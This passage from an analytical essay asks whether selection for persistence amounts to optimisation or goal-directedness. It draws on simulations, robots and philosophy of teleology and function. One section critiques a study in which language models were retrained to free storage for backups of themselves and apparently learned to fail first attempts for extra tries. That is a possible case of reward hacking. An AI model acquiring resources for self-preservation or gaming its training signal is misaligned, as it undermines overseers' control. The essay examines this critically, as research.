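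They did this in three lineages that started from the same model. Up to version 5, all three trained on all the data they had collected. After that, the Terese lineage continued to use all its data, the Miri lineage used only its three most recent batches, and the Katalin lineage used its three best batches. The paper defines "best" in one place by how often the code ran successfully and in another by how much space it freed.

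The table gives the average share of total storage that selected versions freed in separate test runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The paper labels these numbers as percentages, but they must be proportions. It prints 0.031 for the first version of Terese, and in a later test on Windows systems, where it does give percentages, the untrained model freed 3.6 per cent.

| Version | Terese (%) | Miri (%) | Katalin (%) |
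|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (untrained) | 3.1 ± 1.4 | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 4.3 ± 0.4 |
| 2 | 10.9 ± 0.9 | 2.8 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 3.2 |
| 5 | 12.8 ± 2.8 | 6.2 ± 2.0 | 8.9 ± 1.2 |
| 8 | 13.2 ± 2.6 | 8.7 ± 1.4 | 11.4 ± 6.6 |
| 11 | 13.7 ± 1.6 | 8.3 ± 1.9 | 10.5 ± 1.9 |
| 12 | 14.7 ± 2.8 | 9.2 ± 1.8 | 5.8 ± 1.0 |
| 13 | 16.6 ± 0.9 | 9.0 ± 1.9 | 5.7 ± 1.3 |

All three lineages improved for a while, and Terese eventually freed about five times as much storage as the untrained model. Some of the skill carried over to Windows, where the final version of Terese freed 15.7 per cent. The final versions scored two to three and a half percentage points lower on a standard test of general coding.

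The comparison between training methods is much weaker. Terese made more than half of its total gain in the first retraining, when the other two lineages barely changed under the same procedure. By version 5, still under that procedure, Terese was freeing twice as much as Miri. The gap at version 13 is therefore weak evidence about which way of choosing data is better. The confidence intervals come from testing each model three times, so they show how precisely the researchers measured that model but not how much another lineage trained the same way might have differed.

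Miri shows no clear improvement in the test runs after version 8, although Dodgson and colleagues conclude from it that a model can improve indefinitely with limited memory. They also interpret Katalin's low scores at versions 12 and 13 as a continuing decline, but their tables show that both versions trained on the same three batches, so version 13 looks more like a repeat of version 12. The nearly identical results do suggest that something about this combination of data caused the drop.

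### Whether selection by storage excludes reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Dodgson and colleagues claim that their design rules out optimising a proxy and makes reward hacking unstable, because a strategy that does not help a model survive cannot last. They have a point about one kind of cheating, since a model cannot gain storage by writing a persuasive answer for a judge. Its code has to run and change the system.

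The broader claim fails because storage is itself a measure that Dodgson and colleagues chose. They chose it because an agent could use the space to back up copies of itself or its data. In the experiment, however, a version's survival did not depend on backups. A new version replaced the old one when the next batch of data was complete, however much space the old one had gained. If a model found a way to increase the measured space without making room for useful backups, the program would still keep those attempts for training.

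The measurement is also a delivered reward in the sense used here. The program gives each attempt a pass or a fail, as the relay does in Ashby's homeostat, and the procedure that adjusts the model uses the result. The model's aim came from its prompts. Its standing instructions state that its overall goal is to find and free up space for future backups, and a later prompt asks it for strategies to acquire space. The study can therefore show that the model got better at a task it was told to do, but not that selection for survival produced the aim.

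One result in the paper looks like a mild case of the problem the design is supposed to exclude. When code failed, the model received the error message and could try again. In Terese's test runs, the first-attempt success rate fell from 51 per cent at version 3 to zero at version 6. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to write failing code deliberately, because the errors gave them information and extra chances to explore.

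A simpler explanation may be that retraining strengthened the habit of failing first because that habit took up more of the training data. An attempt in which everything works produces three rows of data, and each correction adds another. The researchers gave every row in a successful attempt equal credit, so an attempt with three corrections supplied twice as many rows as one with none, even if both gained the same amount of storage. Between versions 3 and 6, the storage that Terese freed rose only from 12.9 to 13.6 per cent, well within the margin of error, which fits this explanation at least as well. The researchers could test it by giving each successful attempt the same total weight.

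If a model's survival depended directly on storage, the model would have no separate score to exploit. It could still survive in ways that its designers did not want, as Battle's robot did when it spun on the spot.

### Lasting compared with copying

Only the dish isolates the effect of lasting longer. In the other systems, differences in copying account for much or all of the selection, so their results are stronger evidence that goal-like behaviour can evolve without a score than that unequal persistence produces it. Two of them also use a score. Steyven and colleagues' robots broadcast one, and the language model's training data depends on one.

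| System | Do controllers differ in how long they last? | Do they differ in how fast something copies them? | Behaviour that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shkolnikov's dish | Yes, by up to a factor of twenty | No, the program picks survivors at random | Steering towards food |
| mEDEA without food (Bredeche and colleagues) | No, each genome has one generation | Yes, according to the robots they reach | Gathering, often at the sun |
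| mEDEA with food (Bredeche and Montanier) | Partly, since a robot without energy stops early | Yes, according to the robots they reach | Travelling far and approaching food |
| mEDEA with a score (Steyven and colleagues) | Yes, since a robot without energy stops early | Yes, according to the robots they reach and their scores | Searching that varied with the layout of the food |
| Creatures without predefined actions (Pichler and Cañamero) | Yes, according to their energy | Yes, according to the energy they invest | Drifting, foraging and avoiding obstacles |
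| Retrained language model (Dodgson and colleagues) | No, retraining replaces each version | Yes, only successful attempts enter the training data | Freeing more storage, and failing more often at the first attempt |

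## Whether selection for persistence is optimisation pressure

Shkolnikov grants that unequal lifetimes in the dish put optimisation pressure on the population, meaning a systematic tendency to favour variants that rank higher on some measure. He denies only that any objective or reward reaches the controller in charge of a body. A sceptic can reply that this is just a difference in mechanism. If unequal lifetimes favour exactly the behaviour that a reward for staying near food would favour, the controllers came to behave that way for much the same reason as if someone had rewarded them.

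### What the clock selects

The clock of a controller with occupancy q drains at 1 − 0.95q times the normal rate, so higher occupancy means a longer lifetime. Ranking controllers by lifetime therefore also ranks them by occupancy, and a process that favours long life also favours spending time near food.

In the most successful World 2 run, occupancy rose from 0.034 to 0.856. The average drain fell from 0.968 to 0.187, so the average lifetime became about 5.2 times as long. This was still about a quarter of the lifetime a controller would have if it never left the food.

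The calculation assumes that there are exactly two drain rates, that every new controller starts with a full clock and that occupancy has stopped changing. It doesn't require the controllers to be alike. If q is the occupancy of the whole population, its N clocks drain by a total of N(1 − 0.95q) per unit of time. Each expiry uses up one full clock, so the average lifetime is 1/(1 − 0.95q). For a single controller, q depends partly on where its predecessor left the body.

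Suppose someone replaced the clocks with a program that measured each controller's occupancy, q, and removed controllers at random at a rate of 1 − 0.95q. Leaving mutation aside, the mean hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance in hazard, so mean occupancy would rise at 0.95 times the variance in occupancy. The population would probably change in much the same way as it does with clocks, even though this program explicitly scores every controller.

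### Survival as an implicit reward

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, gives the sceptic a more general argument. An agent has some probability of surviving each time step, which depends on its state, and its chance of surviving a whole sequence of states is the product of those probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reinforcement learning maximises sums of step-by-step rewards. So let the reward at each step be

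r = log P(alive at the next step, given the current state)

The total reward for a sequence is then the logarithm of the chance of surviving it. A step with a 99 per cent chance of survival is worth about −0.01, and one with a 50 per cent chance about −0.69. If expiry in the dish were random, at a rate equal to the drain, this reward would be −1 per unit of time away from food and −0.05 near it. Training a reinforcement learner on this reward would therefore favour higher occupancy.

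Yoshida tested the reward on a simulated agent in a three-by-three grid with one food object and one poisonous object. The agent's battery lost 1 unit per step and gained 5 from food. The chance of survival was highest with the battery at 60, and eating the poison halved it. The agent did not know at first which object was which, and it got no bonus for eating. It learned to keep its battery near 60 and avoid the poison, and eventually lived much longer than a randomly acting agent, which lasted no more than about 25 steps.

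Maximising the reward does not always maximise the chance of survival. Yoshida's method maximises the average log of the survival chance, which is a lower bound on the log of the average chance, and the two can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy always gives a 50 per cent chance of survival, while another gives a 90 per cent chance half the time and a 20 per cent chance the other half. The second policy has the higher average chance, at 55 per cent, but averaging its logarithms gives the equivalent of only about 42 per cent, so the reward favours the first.

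Yoshida also assumes that the agent or its body has access to the survival probability, and suggests that evolution may supply this information. No controller in the dish has it. The result shows that selection in the dish can be described as a reward, but not that anything in the dish receives one.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, go further and call selection itself a reward, which would make the clock in the dish a reward too. In their model, copies of an AI agent choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In each generation, only the copies that chose one of the two actions multiply. The "reward frequency" is how often each action leads to copying. It can represent a training program that keeps successful instances, a customer who gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one, or a platform that cuts off an instance for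 breaking a rule.

The main example shows why such a reward may be a poor guide to what is best for an individual. Copies that do the task succeed in 80 per cent of generations, and copies that behave well succeed in the other 20 per cent. Within a generation, the same behaviour succeeds for every copy. The table shows what happens if each successful copy leaves two new ones.

| Share of copies choosing the task | Chance that a given copy succeeds | Long-run growth factor per generation |
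|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.16 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 (extinct the first time conduct pays off) |

A single copy does best by always choosing the task, but a lineage grows fastest when its choices match the frequencies of the outcomes, because each outcome affects all the copies at once. If each copy faced a separate outcome, always choosing the task would be best for the lineage as well. The reversal of the food signal in World 3 also affected every controller at once, so a population that had kept a few controllers with the opposite steering weight should have recovered sooner than a uniform one, even though those few did badly before the reversal.

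Redwood Research uses a similar idea to predict what AI training will produce: a pattern of cognition spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. Reward isn't part of the rule, so it applies equally to reinforcement learning and the dish.

The two still differ in practice. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes death, bankruptcy and reproductive fitness as slow but reliable "outer" losses that constrain faster, more fallible "inner" ones. The dish has only an outer loss. Yoshida's agent receives a number at every step and can change its behaviour before it dies. A controller in the dish can't learn from its clock, and it has no reward signal to tamper with. Shkolnikov leaves open whether existing analyses of reward tampering, in which an agent influences its own reward, apply to selection by persistence.

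It is harder to decide what would have to receive the reward. In Ashby's homeostat, the relay's signal changes the machine's own settings. In the dish, nothing changes a living controller's weights, so no controller receives a reward. But Shkolnikov treats the continuing population and body together as the agent. For that larger unit, replacement works as a learning rule and the clock as its pass-or-fail signal. So even if the controllers receive no reward, the agent as he defines it may still receive one.

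### Four accounts of optimisation

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target a process hits. The measure is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one. If p is one eighth, the result is 3 bits. Calculating p requires a ranking of outcomes and a baseline distribution of outcomes without optimisation. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, likewise assumes a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing.

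In the dish, it makes sense to rank controllers by occupancy and use the random starting controllers as the baseline. Their average occupancy was 0.034, while the most successful run averaged 0.856. Since occupancy can't be negative, at most 0.034/0.856, or about 4 per cent, of the starting controllers could have reached 0.856. A controller with that occupancy therefore represents at least log₂(0.856/0.034), or about 4.7, bits of optimisation. The true figure may be much higher, and testing many random controllers could provide an estimate.

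Such a test would also help show whether a sieve could have produced the result. Typically, only about one in N random members would be as good as the best of N, so a sieve usually yields at most about log₂N bits. A stock of 2,048 controllers would yield 11 bits, and a million thermostats would yield 20. Dawkins's lock requires 108 bits, and cumulative selection can open it in minutes. If the selected controllers measured far more than 11 bits, the original stock very probably contained none as good.

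The marble also scores well on this measure. If it stops within 1 millimetre of the centre of a bowl 20 centimetres across, and we rank positions by height, it has landed in the lowest ten-thousandth of the area, which is worth about 13 bits. Yudkowsky excludes such cases with a further condition. He thinks talk of optimisation is useful when we can predict a narrow outcome but not the steps that lead to it. If a coin always comes up heads, for example, saying that it wants to adds nothing. We can predict the marble's steps from gravity and friction, whereas in the dish it is easier to predict that occupancy will rise than which mutations will raise it. As he acknowledges, this condition depends on what an observer knows, so the answer may differ between observers.

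Bits measure the result of a process, not the optimisation pressure in it. After the signal reversed, the clocks in one of the fixed-mutation populations favoured food as strongly as those in the other populations, so there was pressure towards food. Yet that population's occupancy stayed near zero.

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimisation by robustness instead. An optimising system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations despite disturbances. The system includes whatever does the optimising, so in the dish it includes the copying program as well as the controllers and bodies. The marble meets this definition, which is close to that of an attractor.

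A sieve is robust only to some disturbances. If someone adds bad thermostats to the fish shop, they will eventually ruin themselves, but if someone removes all the stable ones, nothing will bring them back. Cumulative selection can recover from more kinds of disturbance. A single World 2 controller can steer a body back to food after a push, and a varying population can also recover from a reversed sensor, which the frozen populations could not do.

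Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that people use the word "optimisation" for two different things. Selection tries many options and keeps the good ones, while control has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path, and each turn affects which turns are possible later. A filter is the most basic kind of selection, and natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats. Demski says selection and control often occur together, since engineers commonly use a search to find a good controller. In the dish, selection acts on the population and control happens in each body.

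Demski distinguishes controllers in this sense from other things that do a job reliably. A thermostat is a controller because it senses a deviation and acts on it, whereas a bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. The marble is like the bottle cap. The backward push in World 1 falls in between, because it acts on the body without using the sensors. Demski has no formal definition of either category and suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a system.

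The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan. People optimised the cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't run any optimisation procedure. Demski quotes a definition from later work on machine learning that uses this example. It requires an optimiser to search internally for options that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. By this definition, the controllers in the dish aren't optimisers either, because they only add up weighted inputs. The population does undergo a search, but it is unclear whether it has an explicit objective. The program contains the two drain rates but no formula for ranking controllers, and natural selection outside a computer doesn't even have the rates written down. Demski thinks the definition leaves out too much, since a plant can achieve complicated things without any apparent internal search.

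| Account | Sieve | Cumulative selection | Marble in a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | Optimisation, usually up to about log₂N bits | Optimisation, potentially far more bits | High score, but mechanics explains it better |
| Flint's robustness | Partly, as long as some good members remain | Yes | Yes |
| Demski's distinction | Weak selection, in one round | Powerful selection | Neither selection nor control |
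| Filan's bottle cap | No | Only on a loose reading of "represented" | No |

Cumulative selection is clearly optimisation on the first three accounts. On the fourth, a system counts as an optimiser only if it runs a search guided by an objective of its own. That test matters for the controllers, but it is a strange one to apply to the process that produced them, because a process can put a population under optimisation pressure without representing what it favours.

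### When there is no fixed ranking

The ranking by occupancy works because each controller's clock depends on where its own body is. When a variant's success depends on what the rest of the population does, its rank can change even if the variant does not.

The sex ratio is the standard example in biology. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, who produce 100 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average 5 offspring and females 1.25. A son therefore gives his parents four times as many grandchildren as a daughter does, on average, and a tendency to have sons spreads. This advantage shrinks as males become more common and disappears when the sexes are equal in number. If the number of females limits births, a population with more females would grow faster, but selection still returns it to equal numbers.

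The robots that gathered at the sun were in a similar position, because going there helped a robot spread its genome only if others went too. In other cases, type A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no single scale can rank them. The variance result does not apply to any of these cases, because it assumes that each type has a fixed hazard.

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur deals with the sex ratio by ranking states of the whole population. Ratios near 50:50 last longer than ratios far from it, so he treats the population as one entity that selection moves towards the longer-lasting states. This restores a measure, but the measure is now how long a state lasts, which may have little to do with how well the members are doing.

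He illustrates this with Daisyworld, a model planet that Andrew Watson and James Lovelock devised. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet, and white ones reflect it and cool the planet. When both kinds are present, the temperature settles close to the one at which they grow best. Arthur then considers a planet with only black daisies. They spread and warm the planet past their best temperature, until the heat slows their reproduction enough to stop the spread. If some die by chance, the planet cools and the rest grow faster, which warms it again. The daisies therefore grow more slowly than they could in the state that lasts.

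Arthur concludes that selection for persistence is not the same as maximising reproduction or biomass. The example supports this conclusion better for reproduction than for biomass. The planet would have less biomass with fewer black daisies and could not sustain more of them, so the lasting state may well have the most biomass that black daisies alone can maintain.

It's also doubtful that selection is needed to explain the black-daisy planet's temperature, since an ordinary feedback loop explains it. A marble in a gently shaken bowl appears to meet Arthur's three conditions too: its position varies at random, it stays longer in positions near the bottom, and the shaking is too weak to keep throwing it back to the rim. If so, the conditions do not distinguish selection among variants from plain stability.

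### Gradient descent as selection for persistence

The same difficulty affects Arthur's claim that gradient descent, whose steps shrink near the optimum, selects for persistence. His first condition requires features to vary at random, but gradient descent steps in the direction that most reduces the error. Arthur points out that each step uses a random sample of the training data. This makes the steps vary, but their average direction still reduces the error.

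After the food signal in the dish reversed, the program made random mutations to copies, and differences in lifetime determined which mutations spread. A gradient method with a suitable error measure could have moved the steering weight directly from 0.1 towards −0.1. Lifetime affects only which changes the population keeps, whereas in gradient descent the error measure also determines which changes occur.

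Small changes don't always mean that the parameters are good, either. On a flat stretch, where no small adjustment makes much difference, the gradient is close to zero however large the error is, so poor values can last a long time. In a steep, narrow valley, the parameters may move a good deal even close to the optimum. How long parameters last in gradient descent therefore doesn't always reflect how well they score. In the dish it does, because the clock ties lifetime to occupancy.

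### No reward, no criterion, no designer

The claim that nobody told the controllers what to do can be understood in three ways. It is true only in the sense that there was no reward, and only for the individual controllers. This is still a substantial finding, because it rules out the explanation that a controller learned from a score to steer towards food. It doesn't rule out optimisation, which can happen without such learning.

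The dish has a fitness criterion simple enough to write as a formula, so the claim that there was none is wrong. Selection for persistence is optimisation pressure whenever heritable differences in behaviour affect how long controllers last and the resulting ranking stays reasonably steady. If the ranking changes as the population changes, selection still occurs, but it may not push towards any fixed target.

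The claim that no designer chose the outcome is false of the favoured state, which Shkolnikov set, and only partly true of the means of reaching it. To support the claim fully, an experiment would need a favoured state that nobody had tied to survival or copying. The robots that gathered at the sun come closer to this than the dish does, because nobody made the sun itself useful to them.

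## Philosophical criteria that separate pursuing a goal from being stable

Selection for persistence can produce a population of controllers that hold a state, but so does a marble in a bowl, which pursues no goal. Since the 1940s, philosophers and engineers have looked for a condition that a guided torpedo or a feeding bacterium meets and the marble does not. Some proposed conditions on behaviour and others on mechanism or history, so the same controller can meet one condition and fail another.

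### Feedback from the goal

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) tied purpose to negative feedback, in which a system's distance from a goal controls what it does next. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition. People can use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random, whereas a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in itself. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that this definition is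 vague, and for precision they reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that negative feedback controls.

The marble fails the criterion because it is passive. The criterion also excludes a machine that cannot sense light but that someone has aimed at a light. The backward push in Shkolnikov's World 1 is much like that machine, except that nobody aimed it. Selection kept it because it happened to work well with the guidance force.

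The steering controllers in World 2 have negative feedback, because the food-direction signal measures an error and the push reduces it. Reversing the signal makes the same weights produce positive feedback, so whether a controller has negative feedback depends on its surroundings as well as its weights.

The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that people can pursue things that don't exist, such as the Holy Grail or the philosopher's stone, from which nobody receives signals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon heading for its home stream after the stream has dried up. A defender of the feedback account can reply that the error signal may come from something else, such as a smell in the water or an internal record of what the animal is looking for. This reply seems reasonable, but it means that an observer can't always identify the goal by tracing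 a signal back to its source.

### Where the correcting energy comes from

Powers (1995), in *The origins of purpose*, distinguishes control from the equilibrium of a marble in a bowl by asking where the energy for the correction comes from. The marble accelerates back harder the steeper the part of the bowl it reaches, which can look like negative feedback. But the only energy available to bring it back is the energy used to lift it, about 0.005 joules for a 10-gram marble raised 5 centimetres. When a thermostat's capsule turns a gas tap, the gas supplies far more energy than the capsule used. Powers calls this amplification, meaning that a small cause has a large effect by drawing on a separate store of energy.

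Amplification lets a controller cancel most of a disturbance as it happens. In the simplest textbook model, a disturbance that would otherwise shift the temperature by d degrees shifts it by only

d/(1 + G)

where G is the gain, meaning the degrees of correction that the system produces per degree of error. If an open window would cool a room by 10 degrees, a heater with a gain of 1 limits the drop to 5 degrees, and one with a gain of 99 limits it to 0.1.

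Powers requires negative feedback as well as amplification, because a thermostat with one part reversed also draws on the gas supply but makes every error worse. The blind push uses the motor's energy, but it fails his test because it stays the same whatever the error.

Powers also thought that selection would favour control from the beginning of life. He imagined a mixture of chemical species that keep forming and breaking up. Suppose a change in the mixture makes it harder for one species to form accurately. That species will become more common if its own reaction products counteract the change, but it may disappear if they exaggerate it. Catalysts could then add amplification, because a small amount of a catalyst can control a much larger reaction.

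Powers calls the essay speculative and does not identify the molecules. He describes Hayashi and Sakamoto's computer model of an enzyme system, in which the concentration of the product stayed constant while the supply of raw material varied tenfold. The model shows that chemistry can produce strong control, but living cells make the enzyme, so the model does not show how control first arose. Powers's argument is more convincing about why control would spread once it existed.

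Every working thermostat has a purpose under his criterion. Someone who thinks only the thermostat's owner has a purpose will want a further condition.

### Flexible behaviour and independent variables

Other writers started from the flexibility of goal-directed behaviour. According to Lee and McShea, Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be able to change its behaviour in relation to its target, and Richard Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that it must move towards the goal in a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with recovery and explained both by how a system's parts respond to one another. His standard example was mammals' blood, which stays at about 90 per cent water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it.

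The marble has plasticity and recovery too, since it reaches the bottom from any side and returns after a push. Nagel admitted that without a further condition, nearly everything that returns to equilibrium would count as goal-directed. He therefore required the variables involved to be independent of one another. At any given point on the side of a bowl, gravity and the slope determine the force on a marble, so its position and the force can't vary separately. Nagel contrasted this with a Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that a steam engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and reduce the steam supply. With the governor disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the two correspond only because someone connected them.

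Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* considers six ways of making this independence condition precise and rejects them all. Requiring at least two independent variables to affect the system excludes an ideal pendulum, but not one that hangs from a rubber band, since temperature can change the band's length independently of gravity. Requiring two independent restoring forces fails to exclude a pendulum with a steel bob swinging above a magnet. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the blood system, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. Requiring the correction to be independent of the disturbance is even worse, because a goal-directed system matches its correction to the disturbance.

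Nagel later allowed for this by discounting any match that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that the marble no longer rolls back if the bowl is shattered, so the bowl's structure was also responsible for matching the correction to the disturbance. The last criterion he considers is that the connection between the disturbance and the correction must not be "simple and direct". As a counterexample, he describes a pendulum with complicated connections but no goal. It hangs from another pendulum on a rubber band whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall.

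The shattered bowl seems less damaging than the other examples. Disconnecting a governor can leave both it and the engine in working order, but the bowl has no separate connection to remove. Shkolnikov did the equivalent of disconnecting the governor when he removed the food-direction signal from the World 2 controllers. Occupancy fell sharply, even though the body, motor and food remained. The elaborate pendulum also fails Powers's test, despite its waterfall, because a steady magnet returns only the energy it took to pull the bob away.

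Bedau thinks that complexity alone cannot make a stable system goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour must benefit something. A marble in a bowl would be part of a goal-directed system if it served as a creature's organ of balance, or if a person used it to test whether a surface was steady, although it would move just as any other marble in a bowl does. The beneficiary must have interests of its own. A plant is better off with water, but a whirlpool in a draining bath is not, even though it needs a continual supply of water to keep going.

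A controller in the dish lasts longer near food, but on Bedau's view this does not give it an interest in food, any more than the whirlpool has an interest in water. To establish such an interest, someone would first have to show that a controller can be better or worse off. Bedau does not offer a full theory of which things have interests, so his condition gives clear answers for plants and whirlpools but not for a controller in a simulation.

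### Programs and inner representations

The biologist Ernst Mayr called a process goal-directed if a program inside the system guides it to its endpoint. He was thinking mainly of instructions in DNA that natural selection had shaped. This criterion excludes the marble, which follows only physical laws. It also avoids implying that a future goal causes present behaviour, because the program exists before the process starts.

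Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex would count as goal-directed on Mayr's account, since it is programmed but does not seem to pursue anything. Okasha adds that the genome is a poor example of a program because gene activity depends so much on conditions in the cell and its surroundings. He suggests keeping part of Mayr's idea by requiring an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. For instance, a system might compare its actual state with the represented goal and act to reduce the difference. Such a representation would also explain how a salmon can head for a stream that no longer exists.

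Such a representation need not be conscious, but it can be hard to infer from behaviour. *Portia* spiders seem to plan detours around obstacles when they hunt, even when this means losing sight of their prey, but experiments described by Okasha found that they follow a rule based on horizontal lines in their field of vision. A steering controller in the dish also follows a rule, using a weight that turns the food signal into a push, but it has no obvious stored state that represents being near food. A thermostat's setting is a better candidate for such a representation, because the device compares the temperature with it.

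Okasha doubts that this account covers every case that biologists and philosophers have called goal-directed. For example, a tadpole develops into a frog fairly reliably, but it is controversial whether anything in its genome represents a frog.

### Measuring recovery and plasticity

Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition and developed measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed. For recovery, they count how often an entity moves towards the goal and correct for moves that would happen anyway:

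P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

Here G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the share of moves that would be towards the goal if the entity moved at random. P, which they call "persistence", is 1 if every move is towards the goal and 0 if the entity does no better than chance. Their measure doesn't require an observer to disturb the entity, because they treat every position as one from which it might recover.

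The plasticity score comes from plotting the length of each path to the goal against the entity's starting distance from the goal. The score is 1 divided by the slope of the best-fitting line. An entity that always goes straight to the goal scores 1. If each extra centimetre of starting distance adds 2 centimetres to the path, the score is 0.5.

The study applied the measures to *E. coli* in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical increased towards one end, and recorded each bacterium's position every half-second. In most of the channel, about 52 per cent of moves were towards the higher concentration, which gives a recovery score of only about 0.04. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another.

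The researchers also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger. The person moved along the lines of a grid from the centre, and repeated the search 40 times with the source in different places. On average, the person could feel the heat from about 10 centimetres away. Recovery scores were 0.39 to 0.48 within roughly that distance and 0.09 to 0.26 at most greater distances. Plasticity was only 0.18.

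The bacteria had low recovery and high plasticity, and the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and may have several partly independent components. The evidence for degrees is good, because the person's recovery score varied with distance in a single experiment. The evidence for independence is weaker, because it comes from comparing two very different set-ups. For example, the plasticity score for the bacteria includes only those that reached the finishing line. The grid also lowered the person's score, because even a perfect searcher would score only 0.71 on a diagonal route along grid lines, but that effect is too small to explain the whole difference.

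Lee and McShea acknowledge that their measures can't identify which systems have goals. The researcher has to know where the goal is before calculating either measure. A marble that rolled straight to the bottom without overshooting would score 1 on both, well above the bacteria.

Correcting for outside influences would greatly change the recovery score in the dish. Suppose the guidance force alone produced moves towards the food 60 per cent of the time and adding a controller raised this to 70 per cent. The recovery score would be 0.4 with R set at 0.5, but 0.25 with R set at 0.6 to allow for the guidance. A blind push might still get a positive score if it happened to work well with the guidance, so researchers would also need to test the controller with its sensors removed.

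### Functions from differential persistence

The philosopher Larry Wright defined a thing's function by its history, as whatever it does that explains why it is there. This excludes accidental benefits. The sound of a heartbeat helps doctors, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. The "selected effects" theory applies this idea to evolution, defining a trait's function as what natural selection favoured it for.

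A trait can have a function without pursuing a goal. Okasha points out that a stag's antlers are for something but don't pursue anything, since they are not a process or activity. Even behaviour can have a function that differs from its goal. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. He said their goal is to keep the light around them constant, as experiments with artificial light could show, while the function of the movement is to maintain their oxygen supply. Okasha thinks avoiding predators is a more likely function. In either case, the plankton respond to light, but selection favoured the movement for something that usually accompanies the light.

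In Shkolnikov's controllers, steering by the food signal spread because it kept bodies near food, so on this theory keeping bodies near food is its function. But the blind push in World 1 spread for the same reason and has the same function. A behaviour's history can therefore explain why it is there without showing whether it tracks a target.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, extends the theory to things that do not reproduce. In his version, a trait can also get its function from an activity that contributed to its bearer's "differential retention" within a population. One of his examples is the selection of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A young brain has more synapses than it will keep, and those that are not active often enough disappear. Active synapses can also trigger the loss of others. Synapses do not reproduce, but Garson thinks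 the ones that remain have functions because of the activity that preserved them.

If persisting can give a thing a function, then anything that persists might seem to have one. For example, waves wear down the soft rocks on a beach faster than the hard ones, so the hardness of the remaining rocks would have the function of resisting erosion. Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, notes that this could cause trouble for other theories too. Some philosophers define mental representations or disorders in terms of functions, and if functions are everywhere, far too many things might count as either.

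Garson answered that functions require a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Synapses compete in this way, but rocks scattered on a beach don't. Karen Neander then raised the case of a pile of rocks in which the hard ones wear down the soft ones by knocking against them. Garson replied that each rock affects only a few neighbours, which is not enough to make the pile a population.

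In another variation of the example, Bourrat makes the rocks small enough for each wave to lift and mix them, so every rock can knock against many others. On Garson's account, these pebbles would be a population and could have functions, but the larger rocks in the pile would not. This difference seems irrelevant to whether hardness has a function. Bourrat also argues that natural selection doesn't require members of a population to interact. Two plants at the edge of a desert can differ in how well they survive a drought without affecting each other. The simplest models in population genetics also leave out such interactions.

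The fish shop example supports Bourrat's objection. If nobody replaces the ruined thermostats, thermostats in separate tanks don't affect one another, so they have no functions under Garson's theory. If a machine fills the gaps with copies, the thermostats compete for places and can have functions. But in a large shop, each type's share changes in exactly the same way in both cases. Garson could reply that shares are not all that matters, but then the copying would seem more important than the interaction.

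Bourrat accepts that the rocks have a function but calls it uninteresting. He proposes that functions come in degrees, which researchers could measure by how much adaptive change selection has produced. He expects the values to be much lower without multiplication. In the fish shop, this would be true only once new variants had had time to build on old ones. A measure of function would therefore need to account for cumulative selection as well as how quickly the shares changed.

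*Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff, 2023) defends the older requirement that only things produced by some form of reproduction can have selected-effects functions. *Functions and Populations* (Garson, 2024) responds to Garson's critics but keeps the restriction to populations. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology* (Dussault and Bouchard, 2025) asks whether the generalized theory would suit ecology, where the older theory has been hard to apply.

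The dispute matters less for Shkolnikov's dish than for rocks or a single homeostat, because the dish has copying, inheritance and competition for places. Its controllers therefore meet Garson's conditions and probably Roloff's. Even if removal alone could give a population's members functions, this would not show that they had goals, since a hard rock can last without correcting anything.

### Systems that produce the conditions of their own existence

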